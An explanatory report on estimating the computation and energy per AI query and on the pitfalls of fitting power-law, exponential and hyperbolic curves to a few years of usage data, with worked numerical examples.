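# Fitting power laws to the growth of AI query complexity, and the risks of extrapolating from a few years of data

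## What query complexity is and why forecasters fit curves to it

Query complexity is the amount of computation that an AI system performs to answer an average request. It matters for forecasts of how many chips or how much electricity AI will need, because total demand depends on both the number of requests and the computation each one takes. Asking a chatbot to read two hundred pages of contracts and list the clauses that conflict can take more than a hundred times as much energy as asking it for the capital of Peru. The companies that run these systems publish little about the average, and chatbots with a mass audience have existed only since late 2022. A forecaster who needs a value for 2030 or 2040 therefore has only a few years of patchy data, and one option is to fit a curve to that data and extend it.

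A query here means one request together with everything the system does to answer it, including the text it reads and any hidden working it writes before the reply. (Theoretical computer scientists use "query complexity" for the number of questions an algorithm must put to a black box, which is an unrelated idea.)

### Tokens, FLOP and the cost of an answer

Language models read and write text in small units called tokens. For OpenAI's models, a token averages three quarters of an English word, according to *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Computation is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is an addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOPS with a capital S usually means operations per second, which measures a chip's speed. In *Compute and Energy Consumption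 Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021), Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo warn that writers use "compute" for both the amount of computation and its speed.

A simple approximation connects tokens to FLOP. A model's parameters are the numbers it acquired in training. To produce one token, the model multiplies each parameter by some input and adds the result to a running sum. That makes two operations, so a token costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which switch on only some of their parameters for any one token, and only the active ones count. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them at a time. The rule is then:

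computation per query ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

Epoch AI estimated the compute needed to answer a query with GPT-4o, OpenAI's main general-purpose model at the start of 2025. OpenAI had not disclosed the model's size, so Epoch AI assumed 400 billion parameters, with a quarter of them active, and a reply of 500 tokens, or about 400 words. At 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, the reply takes 500 × 2 × 100 billion = 10^14 FLOP.

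Converting this computation to electricity use takes a few more assumptions. An Nvidia H100, the chip Epoch AI assumed, can perform nearly 10^15 FLOP per second, so at full speed it would produce the reply in a tenth of a second. Chips that serve chatbots run far below full speed. Epoch AI guessed 10%, which raises the time to one second. Including its share of the power used by the server and the building, the chip draws up to 1,500 watts, and perhaps 70% of that on average. One second at 1,050 watts is about 0.3 watt-hours (Wh).

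The 2-FLOP rule is less accurate when the user supplies a long text. The model has to process the added tokens and relate each one to those before it. The rule leaves out this second step, which requires computation that grows faster than the length of the text. Epoch AI estimated that a query with 10,000 input tokens uses around 2.5 Wh and one with 100,000 uses almost 40 Wh, or about sixteen times the energy for ten times the text.

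The number of tokens per query can also rise much faster than the FLOP. In an informal test reported by Epoch AI, o3-mini, an early "reasoning" model that writes out its working before it answers, produced about 2.5 times as many tokens as GPT-4o, but OpenAI charged only 44% as much per token for it. If price is any guide to computation, a forecaster comparing the two models would find a large rise in tokens but almost none in FLOP.

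### Where the quantity enters a forecast

The electricity that AI systems use to answer queries is a product of four terms:

electricity = users × queries per user × computation per query × energy per unit of computation

This is true by definition, and the early ChatGPT figures illustrate it. Epoch AI cites 300 million users and 1 billion messages a day, or a little over three messages per user. If each message takes 10^14 FLOP, the system performs 10^23 FLOP a day. If every 10^14 FLOP takes 0.3 Wh, the system uses 300 million Wh a day, an average of 12.5 megawatts.

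Forecasters have some data for most of these terms. Companies sometimes announce user numbers and message counts. The energy chips use per operation has fallen fairly regularly for years, though estimates of the pace differ. DNV's *Energy Transition Outlook 2025* (2025), the annual forecast of a Norwegian energy consultancy, cites an improvement of roughly 40% a year in leading AI hardware, while DNV's *Chart of the month* (2026) estimates that computation per unit of energy doubles every three years.

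Computation per query has no such record, and even whether it is rising or falling is debatable. Better algorithms let a smaller model give the same answer with less computation, but users then give models harder tasks. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the energy needed for a given AI task is falling at least tenfold a year while energy-hungry uses spread. Reasoning models increase the computation per query. In a German test described in Science News' *How much energy does your AI prompt use?*, they averaged 543.5 tokens a question, against 37.7 for standard models. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that the energy chatbots use "could easily go up or down over time".

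Leaving query complexity at today's value doesn't avoid the problem, because it assumes zero growth. The four terms are multiplied together, so a tenfold error in this one makes the electricity forecast wrong by a factor of ten, even if the other three are accurate.

### A worked example for 2030

Published totals often contain an unstated assumption about energy per query. IEEE Spectrum's *The Hidden Behemoth Behind Every AI Answer* (2025) cites an estimate from a report by Schneider Electric, the French energy-equipment company, that all generative AI queries consume 15 terawatt-hours (TWh, trillion watt-hours) in 2025 and will use 347 TWh by 2030. The 2030 total corresponds to 329 billion queries a day, or about 120 trillion a year, which works out to 2.9 watt-hours per query.

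OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in June 2025 that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh (quoted in Willison, 2025). The 2030 figure is about 8.5 times as high. Altman gave no method, and Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, objects that the statement leaves out a lot. Altman's figure is still close to Epoch AI's 0.3 Wh, and Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, finds that company figures for a typical text query seem to converge around that value.

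An 8.5-fold rise in energy per query between 2025 and 2030 implies a larger rise in computation per query, because chips become more efficient over that period. If computation per unit of energy doubles every three years, it grows 3.2-fold in five years, so the average query would take about 27 times as much computation in 2030 as in 2025. If computation per unit of energy instead grows 40% a year, the multiple is about 46. In either case, query complexity would have to double roughly every year.

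There are good reasons to be wary of that result. Neither the 347 TWh nor the 329 billion appears in Schneider Electric's announcement or in its overview of the underlying report, *Artificial Intelligence and electricity* (Paccou and Wijnhoven, 2024). The announcement describes four scenarios, ranging from sustainable development to an energy crisis, and says they are "not predictions", so a single number for 2030 represents at best one of several possible paths.

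The starting point is even less certain. Altman's 0.34 Wh describes ChatGPT, whereas the 15 TWh for 2025 covers all generative AI. If every generative AI query had used 0.34 Wh that year, 15 TWh would have covered about 120 billion queries a day, but ChatGPT was handling only around 1 billion messages a day at the start of the year. If the average query already used 2.9 Wh in 2025, 15 TWh would cover about 14 billion queries a day, and the whole increase to 347 TWh would come from more queries, with no growth in energy per query. That 2.9 Wh is very near the 3 Wh that many writers quoted for a ChatGPT query from 2023 on. Epoch AI rejected the 3 Wh estimate mainly because it was based on 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output per query, far more than a typical chat uses. The same two totals are therefore compatible with an 8.5-fold rise in energy per query or with none, depending on the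 average assumed for 2025.

### Drawing the curve

Some forecasters model the causes instead of fitting a curve, as Paccou and Wijnhoven did. *Feeding the Machine*, by Özgün, McConnell and colleagues, also takes this approach, using a DNV model of data centres that runs from 1980 to 2060 and has nine feedback loops linking prices, chip production, efficiency and the power grid. Such models need a number for every link, and for a young technology many of those numbers are guesses. Much of the appeal of curve-fitting is that it requires only a series of past values and a formula.

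In an early example, Desislavov and colleagues collected figures for the computation that image-recognition systems need to classify one picture. It rose more than 700-fold, from 1.42 billion FLOP for AlexNet in 2012 to 1,040 billion for the most accurate system of 2021, or about a doubling every year. An exponential curve fits the most accurate systems of each year well, but a second curve, fitted to all the systems in the data, rises less steeply. EfficientNet-B1, from 2019, needed no more computation than AlexNet and classified 79% of pictures correctly, compared with AlexNet's 57%. According to the paper, the systems that become popular in industry are usually these efficient successors. The steeper curve would therefore have misled someone estimating the computation for an average query, which depends on the systems people actually use.

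Forecasters mostly choose among four shapes, which log-linear and log-log graph paper help to tell apart. Log-linear paper has an ordinary time axis, and each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Log-log paper also scales the time axis this way, so one, ten and a hundred years after the starting date are equally spaced. In the table, t is time, t0 is the starting date and T is the date at which a hyperbolic curve becomes infinite.

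| Growth | Formula | What stays constant | On log-linear paper | On log-log paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + kt | Amount added per year | Rises and flattens | Straight with slope 1 if it starts from zero at t0, otherwise curved |
| Exponential | y = A·e^(gt) | Factor per year | Straight | Bends upward |
| Power law in time | y = A(t − t0)^b | Factor per doubling of the time since t0 | Rises and flattens | Straight, with slope b |
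| Hyperbolic | y = A/(T − t)^k | Factor per halving of the time left until T | Bends upward, vertical at T | Bends upward, vertical at T |

Suppose the average query takes 1 unit of computation one year after the starting date and 4 units a year later. All four formulas can pass through both points. By year ten, the linear curve reaches 28, the power law (with exponent b = 2) reaches 100, and the exponential reaches 262,144. The simplest hyperbola (k = 1) becomes infinite four months after the second measurement. A power law of this kind can look explosive at first, but its percentage growth slows. It quadruples between years one and two and grows by 23% between years nine and ten. Its later values depend heavily on the exponent and the starting date.

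### Other things that go by the name of power law

The "scaling laws" of AI research are also power laws, but they don't include time as a variable. They relate a model's error, or "loss", to the resources used to train it, for example as L = (C0/C)^α, where C is the computation used in training, C0 is a constant and α is a small exponent. Deloitte traces the first such law for generative AI to a 2020 paper. *AI training energy*, a note from the consultancy Thunder Said Energy, describes the resulting worry that each small improvement takes enormously more computation. If α is 0.05, for example, halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation.

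To predict from a scaling law how large a query will be in 2030, forecasters also have to assume how fast developers will add resources. The resulting forecast need not be a power law in time. For example, if training computation grows exponentially, the loss in the formula above falls exponentially.

Energy models also use other power laws. In Özgün and colleagues' model, the price of a chip falls as a power of the cumulative number produced, a relation economists call a learning curve, and power consumption depends on a power of the size of the chip's features. Price and power consumption depend on time only through the pace of production and miniaturisation.

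A power-law distribution, by contrast, describes the spread of query sizes at one moment, so it can't show whether the average will rise. If the share of queries larger than x falls in proportion to a power of x, most queries are small and a few are very large. In a hypothetical example using Epoch AI's figures, 99 queries in 100 use 0.3 Wh and the last uses 40 Wh. The average is then about 0.7 Wh, more than double the typical query, and a survey that missed the rare large queries would badly underestimate it.

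### Two meanings of "an order of magnitude forward"

Extending a trend by an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, can refer to either quantity or time. Often it refers to quantity, as in the headline of Axios' *AI power demand to grow tenfold by 2030, new report says* (2025), which covers DNV's outlook. When it refers to time, the measure is how far the lead time (the distance from the last data point to the forecast date) exceeds the length of the record. DNV's outlook runs to 2060. Anyone who extended a curve that far in late 2026, using data that began with ChatGPT in late 2022, would be forecasting 34 years ahead from four years of data.

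How long a tenfold rise takes depends on the curve. A quantity that doubles every year grows tenfold in 3.3 years, whatever the date. On a power law with an exponent of 2, a tenfold rise from the level reached four years after the starting date takes nearly nine more years. On the same curve, the quantity grows a hundredfold when the time since the starting date increases tenfold.

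## What the data on tokens and compute per query show

The longest public record of tokens per request comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from developers and other users to more than 300 models. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), who work at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed its logs up to November 2025. They had token counts for billions of requests but could not see the text. The average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000, and the average reply, including the hidden reasoning of reasoning models, grew from about 150 to 400.

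The growth rate is less certain than these endpoints. Aubakirova and colleagues write in one place that prompt length grew fourfold over the past year, and in another that it grew fourfold since early 2024, which would be a little over twofold a year. They also report that the average for prompts and replies combined rose from under 2,000 tokens in late 2023 to over 5,400 in late 2025, or about 1.64-fold a year. That combined figure doesn't match their separate averages for prompts and replies, which add up to 6,400. Over five years, growth of 1.64-fold a year would produce about a twelvefold increase, while fourfold a year would produce about a thousandfold increase.

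Much of the increase comes from programming. Programming prompts routinely exceed 20,000 tokens, while prompts for other purposes stayed fairly flat in length over the months for which OpenRouter has categories. Programming grew from about 11% of all tokens in early 2025 to more than half by late in the year. If programming prompts average 20,000 tokens and account for half the total, they make up only about 15% of requests, and the other 85% average about 3,500 tokens. If every request became a 20,000-token programming request, the average prompt would grow another 3.3-fold, and any further growth would require longer programming prompts. Aubakirova and colleagues report that programming prompts are getting longer, and faster than prompts in general.

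The mix of users behind these figures also changed. According to a16z's *The State of AI*, OpenRouter's traffic grew from roughly 10 trillion tokens a year to more than 100 trillion by mid-2025, so most of the later requests come from use that wasn't on the platform at the start. OpenRouter is also a modest part of the market, handling just over 1 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, when OpenAI's service for developers averaged 8.6 trillion. Its data exclude conversations in the ChatGPT and Gemini apps, where most of the public uses AI.

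### Figures for particular kinds of query

Other sources give the length or energy of one kind of query at a single date. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) distinguish ordinary queries, with a median reply of 300 tokens, from long reasoning queries, with a median of 5,000. They chose these medians as inputs to a simulation, citing earlier work on chatbot conversations and answers to benchmark questions, rather than measuring them from Microsoft's traffic. They also fixed the prompt at 500 tokens, a twelfth of the OpenRouter average. For models with more than 200 billion parameters, the simulation gives a median of 0.31 Wh for an ordinary query and 3.91 Wh for a long one.

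The calculated energy for a billion queries rises from 0.7 to 1.7 gigawatt-hours if one query in ten is long. The average energy per query more than doubles, even though each kind of query uses as much energy as before.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses three request profiles, each with 1,000 tokens of output. The prompt has 8,000 tokens for general use and either 25,000 or 128,000 for agents, which are systems that carry out a task in many steps. These sizes are also assumptions. Epoch AI rounded the OpenRouter averages up to 8,000 and 1,000 because hardware tests often use those sizes. (It gives OpenRouter's average reply as about 800 tokens, twice the figure in the OpenRouter study.) Data on coding requests provide some support for the 25,000 figure. The 128,000 figure is based on anecdotal reports that coding sessions can reach several hundred thousand tokens.

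*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 published energy estimates from 13 sources, covers the widest range of tasks. Bahi adjusts the estimates so that they all include the server and the building's overhead, then takes the median of a selected set for each task.

| Task | Energy (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Estimates behind the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 7 |
| Chat over a long document (about 10,000 tokens) | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 | 3 |
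| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 10 |
| Very long input (about 100,000 tokens) | 40 | none given | 1 |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | 1 |
| One developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 | 2 |

The first row is the most reliable. Five estimates for the standard ChatGPT or Gemini model, or for a similar large system, fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. The evidence is much weaker for the rows below it. Nine of the ten estimates for reasoning answers come from a single modelling study, and the figures for agents come from two people who analysed logs of their own work. Across the whole database, 98 estimates come from modelling and only 22 from direct measurement.

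The table lists chatbots, reasoning models and coding agents in the order they appeared, but it doesn't show how the average query changed over time. People still ask short questions, and calculating an average would require the share of queries of each kind, which the table doesn't give.

### From a chat turn to an agent run

In 2023, a query was nearly always one message and one reply. An agent asked to fix a bug may now call the model dozens of times as it reads files, runs tests and revises its work. This report counts that whole run as one query. But OpenRouter's logs record each call separately, and Oviedo and colleagues also define a query as one prompt and one completion.

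Suppose an agent answers one query by making 40 model calls, each with 25,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. OpenRouter would log 40 requests of 26,000 tokens each, but the person made a single query that used 1.04 million tokens. A forecaster can count either requests or queries if they do so consistently, but user surveys and company announcements tend to count the messages people send. Multiplying those counts by the tokens in a single model call would understate this agent's token use by a factor of 40.

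The opposite mistake exaggerates growth. Someone who used 0.34 Wh for a chat answer as the 2023 value and 150 Wh for an agent task as the 2026 value would find a 440-fold increase in three years, most of it from comparing a single message with a whole task. The effect of agents on the true average depends on how common they are. If a person sends 20 short questions and gives an agent one task, the 21 queries average about 7.5 Wh, or 22 times the energy of a chat answer. A forecaster who is unsure whether agents handle 1% or 5% of requests is therefore unsure of the average by a factor of more than four, even if Bahi's figures are exactly right.

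### From tokens to computation

Token counts, however accurate, don't measure computation, because some tokens take far more computation than others. One reason is caching, which stores intermediate results for each token in a prompt and can reuse them if a later call starts with the same text. Caching saves agents a lot of computation because they resend the same instructions and files at every step.

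Simon Couch, one of the two analysts whose logs Bahi uses, estimates 1,950 Wh per million tokens of output, 390 Wh per million tokens of fresh input and 39 Wh per million tokens read from the cache. At these rates, a request with 25,000 tokens of fresh input and 1,000 of output uses 11.7 Wh. If 80% of the input comes from the cache, the share Epoch AI assumes when it prices coding work, the same request uses 4.7 Wh. The cache figure is very uncertain. No provider publishes it, and the other analyst, Zeke Hausfather, tries values from 1% to 25% of the energy of fresh input.

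At Couch's energy rates, the growth in OpenRouter's average prompt and reply lengths implies a 3.6-fold rise in energy per query if none of the input is cached. If the cached share of input instead rose from zero to 80% over the period, the rise is only 1.6-fold. The published averages for prompt length combine cached and uncached input, so we can't tell from them which estimate is closer to the truth.

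Context length, the amount of text the model has to take into account, works in the other direction. Epoch AI extends the rule of 2 FLOP per active parameter with a second term:

FLOP per token ≈ 2 × active parameters + 2 × (d_k + d_v) × context length × heads × layers

The second term is the compute needed to relate a token to the ones before it. Each layer does this in several parallel units called attention heads, and d_k and d_v are the sizes of the lists of numbers that each head works with. The model's design fixes every quantity in this term except the context length, so the extra compute per token grows in proportion to the context length. The extra compute for a whole prompt grows with the square of its length.

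Epoch AI estimated how fast a fixed stock of chips could generate text with Kimi K2.6, an open model, including the time the chips spend moving data. The chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. Each request produces 1,000 tokens of output, so a request with the longer prompt takes about 40 times as much chip time, although the prompt is only 16 times as long. These figures assume that the model processes the whole prompt from scratch.

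The computation per token also depends on the size of the model. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion for each token, so by the simple rule each token takes about a third of the computation that Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4o. Aubakirova and colleagues found that users of open models on OpenRouter moved from small models to medium and large ones, which probably raised the computation per token. But proprietary models handled about 70% of the tokens, and their developers mostly keep the sizes secret, so no one outside those companies can convert the OpenRouter record into FLOP without guessing how the average model's size changed.

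Prices are a poor substitute for data on compute per query. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI doubles its input price when a request exceeds 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic charges the same rate at any length. The two companies' models may well differ in what long prompts cost to run, but pricing policies are weak evidence of that.

### Mean and median

Total demand equals the number of queries times the mean demand per query, so a forecast needs the mean. Companies often publish the median, which describes a typical query. Google's figure of 0.24 Wh is for the median text prompt in its Gemini apps. Sam Altman gave a figure of 0.34 Wh for an "average" query but didn't say which kind of average he meant.

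Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, estimated how much the difference matters for Australian universities. They had no meter readings, so they used a model that draws token counts for six kinds of request, from general chat to deep problem solving, and calculates the energy of each from assumptions about the AI model and the chips. The median request in the model uses 0.297 Wh, close to the companies' figures, which Garland and Heneghan had not used to tune it. The mean is 0.797 Wh, 2.7 times as much. The top 10% of requests use 57.8% of the energy, and the top 1% use 22.6%.

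They then simulated a year of use at a university with 20,000 students. Multiplying the electricity used by a typical query by the number of messages people type understates total use by a factor of about 3.4 at present. Part of the gap comes from the minority of requests that use much more electricity, and part from the extra calls that agents make. In a scenario for 2030 with heavy use of agents, the factor is about 15.

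These results depend on the mix of requests, and the authors call the mix behind the 2.7 illustrative. The model also discards any request over 128,000 tokens, although current OpenAI and Anthropic models accept about a million, so real traffic could be more skewed. The mean is very likely well above the median, because a small share of long requests is enough to raise it. But the size of the gap comes from a model, and nobody has checked it against a university's actual consumption.

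The gap can also change over time. In a log-normal distribution, a common model for quantities with a long upper tail, the ratio of the two is:

mean / median = e^(σ²/2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the quantity, so it measures how widely queries differ in size. With σ = 1.4, the mean is 2.7 times the median, as in Garland and Heneghan's results. If σ rose to 2 while the median stayed the same, the ratio would be 7.4. The mean would grow 2.8-fold, but a forecaster tracking medians would record no growth.

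*Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) uses a 90-day export of OpenRouter's logs with daily totals for each model. Dividing tokens by requests gives a mean, which is the right statistic, but the median and the spread can't be recovered from it. The company medians and the OpenRouter means therefore can't be joined into one longer series.

### Harder tasks and more efficient answers

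The number of tokens needed for a fixed set of tasks can fall quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 on its low-effort setting needed only about 5 million for a similar score, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). Token use fell nearly ninefold, but the cost fell only about threefold because each GPT-5.2 token was more expensive. If GPT-5.2 also does more computation per token, as its higher price may indicate, the saving in FLOP was much smaller than the saving in tokens.

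Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a similar pattern across tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. The price of reaching a given score fell about five- to tenfold a year, though much of the progress in top scores came from models that cost more to run. Cheaper hardware and economic forces account for some of the fall in price, so the computation needed must have fallen by less. Epoch AI adds that small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere, so benchmarks may overstate their ability.

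Google's data come closer to measuring ordinary use. The company reports that the energy used by its median Gemini text prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. Bahi cites this drop as a sign of how quickly such values go out of date. The figure measures energy, not computation, and a median would miss growth in a minority of very long requests. Still, it is one of the few full-year comparisons from inside a large provider, and its downward trend contrasts with the rise in the OpenRouter record.

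Growth in computation per query can also mean either that tasks are getting bigger or that models are using more computation on tasks of the same size. Researchers often call both "inference scaling", but there is a good case for using the term only for the second. Suppose a person would charge $100 for an hour's work and a model does it for $5. If a later model does a four-hour job for $20, the cost per job has quadrupled but is still 5% of what a person would charge. If the later model instead costs $20 for the original one-hour job, the cost has risen from 5% to 20% of the human price.

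Both cases raise query complexity by the same amount, so a forecaster looking only at tokens can't tell them apart. But spending on the same job can rise only until the model costs as much as the person, which is another fivefold in this example. The size of jobs has no such limit, provided that models can handle longer work, an ability that METR's task time horizon tracks. The two cases are harder to separate when work is loosely specified, because a model that lacks an experienced engineer's background knowledge may explore many wrong approaches, and its cost can then rise faster than the size of the job.

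A related dispute is about how long high costs last. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that recent training methods improve models largely by letting them make use of longer outputs, so users pay for the gains with every query. Epoch AI accepts much of this for new capabilities but expects the cost of each one to fall quickly afterwards. Epoch AI has the better evidence on tasks that stay the same. But the average query won't necessarily shrink, because users may move on to the next expensive task as soon as the last one becomes cheap. OpenRouter's logs can't show which effect is larger, because they record token counts but not the size of the task or whether the model got it right.

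### How many yearly points there are

Estimating growth requires at least two values with the same unit, the same statistic and a similar group of users, and few of the sources provide them.

| Series | Dates | Change | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens per model call on OpenRouter | Late 2023 to late 2025 | Up about 1.6- to 4-fold a year | Users and tasks changed; an agent run counts as many calls |
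| Energy of Google's median text prompt | May 2024 and May 2025 | Down 33-fold | Median; energy rather than FLOP |
| Output tokens for the same maths score | April and December 2025 | Down nearly ninefold | Fixed task, so no information on demand |
| Energy or length by type of query | One date per source | None | No shares for each type, and no earlier value |

We have only three yearly points for tokens per model call, from late 2023, late 2024 and late 2025. OpenRouter's logs can supply weekly averages, which would give about a hundred values to fit, and the fit might look very precise. But those values would still cover only two years and a single large shift towards programming. None of these sources provides even two comparable points for FLOP per query when an agent run is counted as one query.

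A power law in time has three adjustable parameters (A, t0 and b), so it can usually pass exactly through three rising points, leaving no data to test the fit.

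## How a power law in time is fitted, and what the exponent and offset do

Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, reviewed 25 studies that extrapolate trends and noted that a forecast's success depends on choosing a suitable curve. For a power law in time, y = A(t − t0)^b, that choice includes the starting date t0, which is easy to overlook. Changing t0 can change the forecast severalfold, and a few years of data are rarely enough to determine t0.

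### Fitting with the starting date fixed

Suppose the average query takes 1 unit of computation in the first year of a record, then 3, 6 and 10 units in the next three years. (These values are invented, because no public series of this kind exists for FLOP per query.) The formula has three unknowns, A, t0 and b. The simplest approach is to choose t0 in advance, because finding the other two is then a straight-line fit. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

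ln y = ln A + b × ln(t − t0)

On a graph of ln y against ln(t − t0), this is a straight line with slope b. If the forecaster puts t0 one year before the first value, the four points are:

| Years since t0 | ln(t − t0) | y | ln y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 3 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 6 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 10 | 2.30 |

Linear regression finds the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical gaps between it and the points. Here that line has a slope of 1.66 and meets the vertical axis at −0.02, so b is 1.66 and A is e^(−0.02), or 0.98. Five years after the last value, t − t0 is 9 and the curve reaches about 37.

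The choice of t0 is harder to justify than the arithmetic, because the t0 that fits best needn't match any event. If b is positive, the formula gives y = 0 at t0. For query complexity, a forecaster might set t0 to the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 or the release of its predecessor GPT-3 in 2020, but queries already took some computation on both dates.

One way to reduce the guesswork is to repeat the regression for many values of t0 and keep the one that fits best. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, did this with the number of US patents. Their curve was hyperbolic, so t0 was the future date at which it becomes infinite. For each candidate date they regressed the log of the patent count on the log of the time remaining, and 2027 fitted best. They used only the latest part of the record, and warn that deciding which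 part to use is "far from simple".

### Searching for all the unknowns at once

Nonlinear least squares treats t0 as one more unknown. A computer starts from a guess for A, t0 and b, adds up the squared gaps between the curve and the data, and adjusts the guess until no small change reduces the total. The search can also include an additive constant c:

y = c + A(t − t0)^b

The constant could represent a fixed overhead, such as the standing instructions that a chatbot processes before every message.

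For the invented series, this four-parameter curve can match every point exactly, with t0 a year and a half before the first value, b = 2, A = 0.5 and c = −0.125. The perfect match is no evidence for the curve, because the curve has as many parameters as the series has points. The negative value of c also makes no sense as an overhead.

Only two of the four unknowns, t0 and b, need a search, because once they are fixed the formula is linear in c and A, and ordinary regression finds the best values directly. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, recommend this method, called variable projection, for AI scaling laws, where they fix the exponents and solve for the other constants. For a curve in time, a forecaster can use it to see how well each combination on a grid of t0 and b fits, including those nearly as good as the best, which an ordinary search doesn't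 report.

### How the assumed error changes the fit

Regression on logs and least squares on the raw values can give different exponents for the same data and t0 because they assume different kinds of error. Regression on logs assumes multiplicative error, so a 20% error is as likely when the value is 1 as when it is 10. Least squares on raw values assumes additive error, so an error of one unit is equally likely at any value. In the invented series, a 10% gap is 0.1 units at the start and 1 unit at the end. Because the gaps are squared, the later one counts a hundred times as much in the raw fit, while the two count equally in the log fit.

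With t0 set one year before the first value, fitting the raw values gives b = 1.73, close to the 1.66 from fitting their logs. A bad data point affects the two fits very differently. Changing the first value from 1 to 1.5 would lower b to 1.36 in the log fit but only to 1.64 in the raw fit. Changing the last value from 10 to 15 would raise b to 1.88 in the log fit and to about 2.7 in the raw fit.

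Researchers disagree about whether to fit a power law to the original values or to their logs. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling-law papers, advise against converting to logs for a linear fit, because the conversion exaggerates errors at small values. Czech and colleagues use additive error because they found no strong evidence in six sets of real experiments that the scatter changes with scale. But Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, report from informal experience that fits to log values extrapolate better.

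For query complexity, the case for fitting in logs seems stronger, because errors in the published figures tend to be multiplicative. For example, two sources give OpenRouter's average reply as 400 and 800 tokens, a factor of two apart. But a log fit runs through the middle of the data in ratio terms, so when the scatter is large, the forecast is closer to the median of the possible values than to their mean, which is higher.

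### Growth rates and projections

The growth rate that a fitted curve implies is the slope of ln y over time. Differentiating ln A + b × ln(t − t0) gives:

growth rate = b/(t − t0)

The rate halves whenever the time since t0 doubles. A curve with b = 2 grows at a rate of 0.5 a year four years after t0, and at 0.25 a year eight years after. (These are continuous rates. A steady rate of 0.5 multiplies a quantity by e^0.5, or 1.65, over a year.)

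To project from now to a target date, divide the curve's value on the second date by its value on the first. A cancels, leaving:

projection factor = ((target − t0)/(now − t0))^b

The forecast therefore depends on the exponent b and on the ratio of the process's age at the target date to its age today. An earlier start date t0 makes the process older today, so the same five years increase its age by a smaller percentage. But an earlier t0 also requires a larger b to fit the same past growth, and the larger b has the greater effect, so the forecast rises.

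Suppose the current growth rate is 0.5 a year and we want to project five years ahead. If t0 was four years ago, b must be 2 and the quantity grows 5.1-fold. If t0 was ten years ago, b is 5 and the quantity grows 7.6-fold. If it was a hundred years ago, b is 50 and the quantity grows 11.5-fold. In general, if g is the current rate and a is the time since t0, the quantity grows by a factor of (1 + h/a)^(ga) over h years. With g held fixed, this factor tends to e^(gh) as a grows, or 12.2 in this example, which is the growth an exponential at that rate would give, so an exponential is the limiting case of a power law as t0 moves further into the past.

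The formula also works when t0 is in the future, if b is negative. Both t − t0 and b are then negative, so the growth rate is positive, and it rises as t0 approaches. This gives the hyperbolic curve, which diverges at t0. If t0 is ten years ahead and b is −5, the growth rate today is again 0.5 a year, but the quantity grows 32-fold in five years and becomes infinite in ten.

The same family of curves can be described by how the annual increase depends on the current level, y. For a power law in time, the increase is proportional to y^(1 − 1/b), so with b = 2 it grows as the square root of y. For an exponential it is proportional to y, and for a hyperbola it grows faster than y. Solé and colleagues found all three in their patent record. The power of y was about 1 during the industrial revolution, about 0.5 from then until the late twentieth century, and about 2 in the latest period (the value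 is 1.5 in one of the paper's figures). Someone who fitted only one period would have concluded that patents grow exponentially, as a power law in time, or hyperbolically, depending on the period.

### Six curves with the same growth so far

A short record usually determines the total growth fairly well but not the shape of the curve. Each curve in the table rises tenfold over a three-year record, like the invented series, and continues for another five years. Once t0 is chosen, the first and last of the four points are enough to set b and draw the curve.

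| Curve | Exponent b | Growth rate at the last point (per year) | Value halfway through the record | Growth over the next five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, t0 0.5 years before the first point | 1.18 | 0.34 | 5.2 | 2.9-fold |
| Power law, t0 1 year before | 1.66 | 0.42 | 4.6 | 3.8-fold |
| Power law, t0 3 years before | 3.32 | 0.55 | 3.8 | 7.5-fold |
| Power law, t0 10 years before | 8.78 | 0.68 | 3.4 | 17-fold |
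| Exponential | none | 0.77 | 3.2 | 46-fold |
| Hyperbola that diverges 7 years after the last point | −6.46 | 0.92 | 2.9 | about 3,300-fold |

In the second row, for example, t0 is one year before the first point, so the time since t0 goes from one year to four. Then 4^b must equal 10, and b is ln 10/ln 4, or 1.66. Five years later, the time since t0 is nine years, and the curve has grown by a further factor of (9/4)^1.66, or 3.8.

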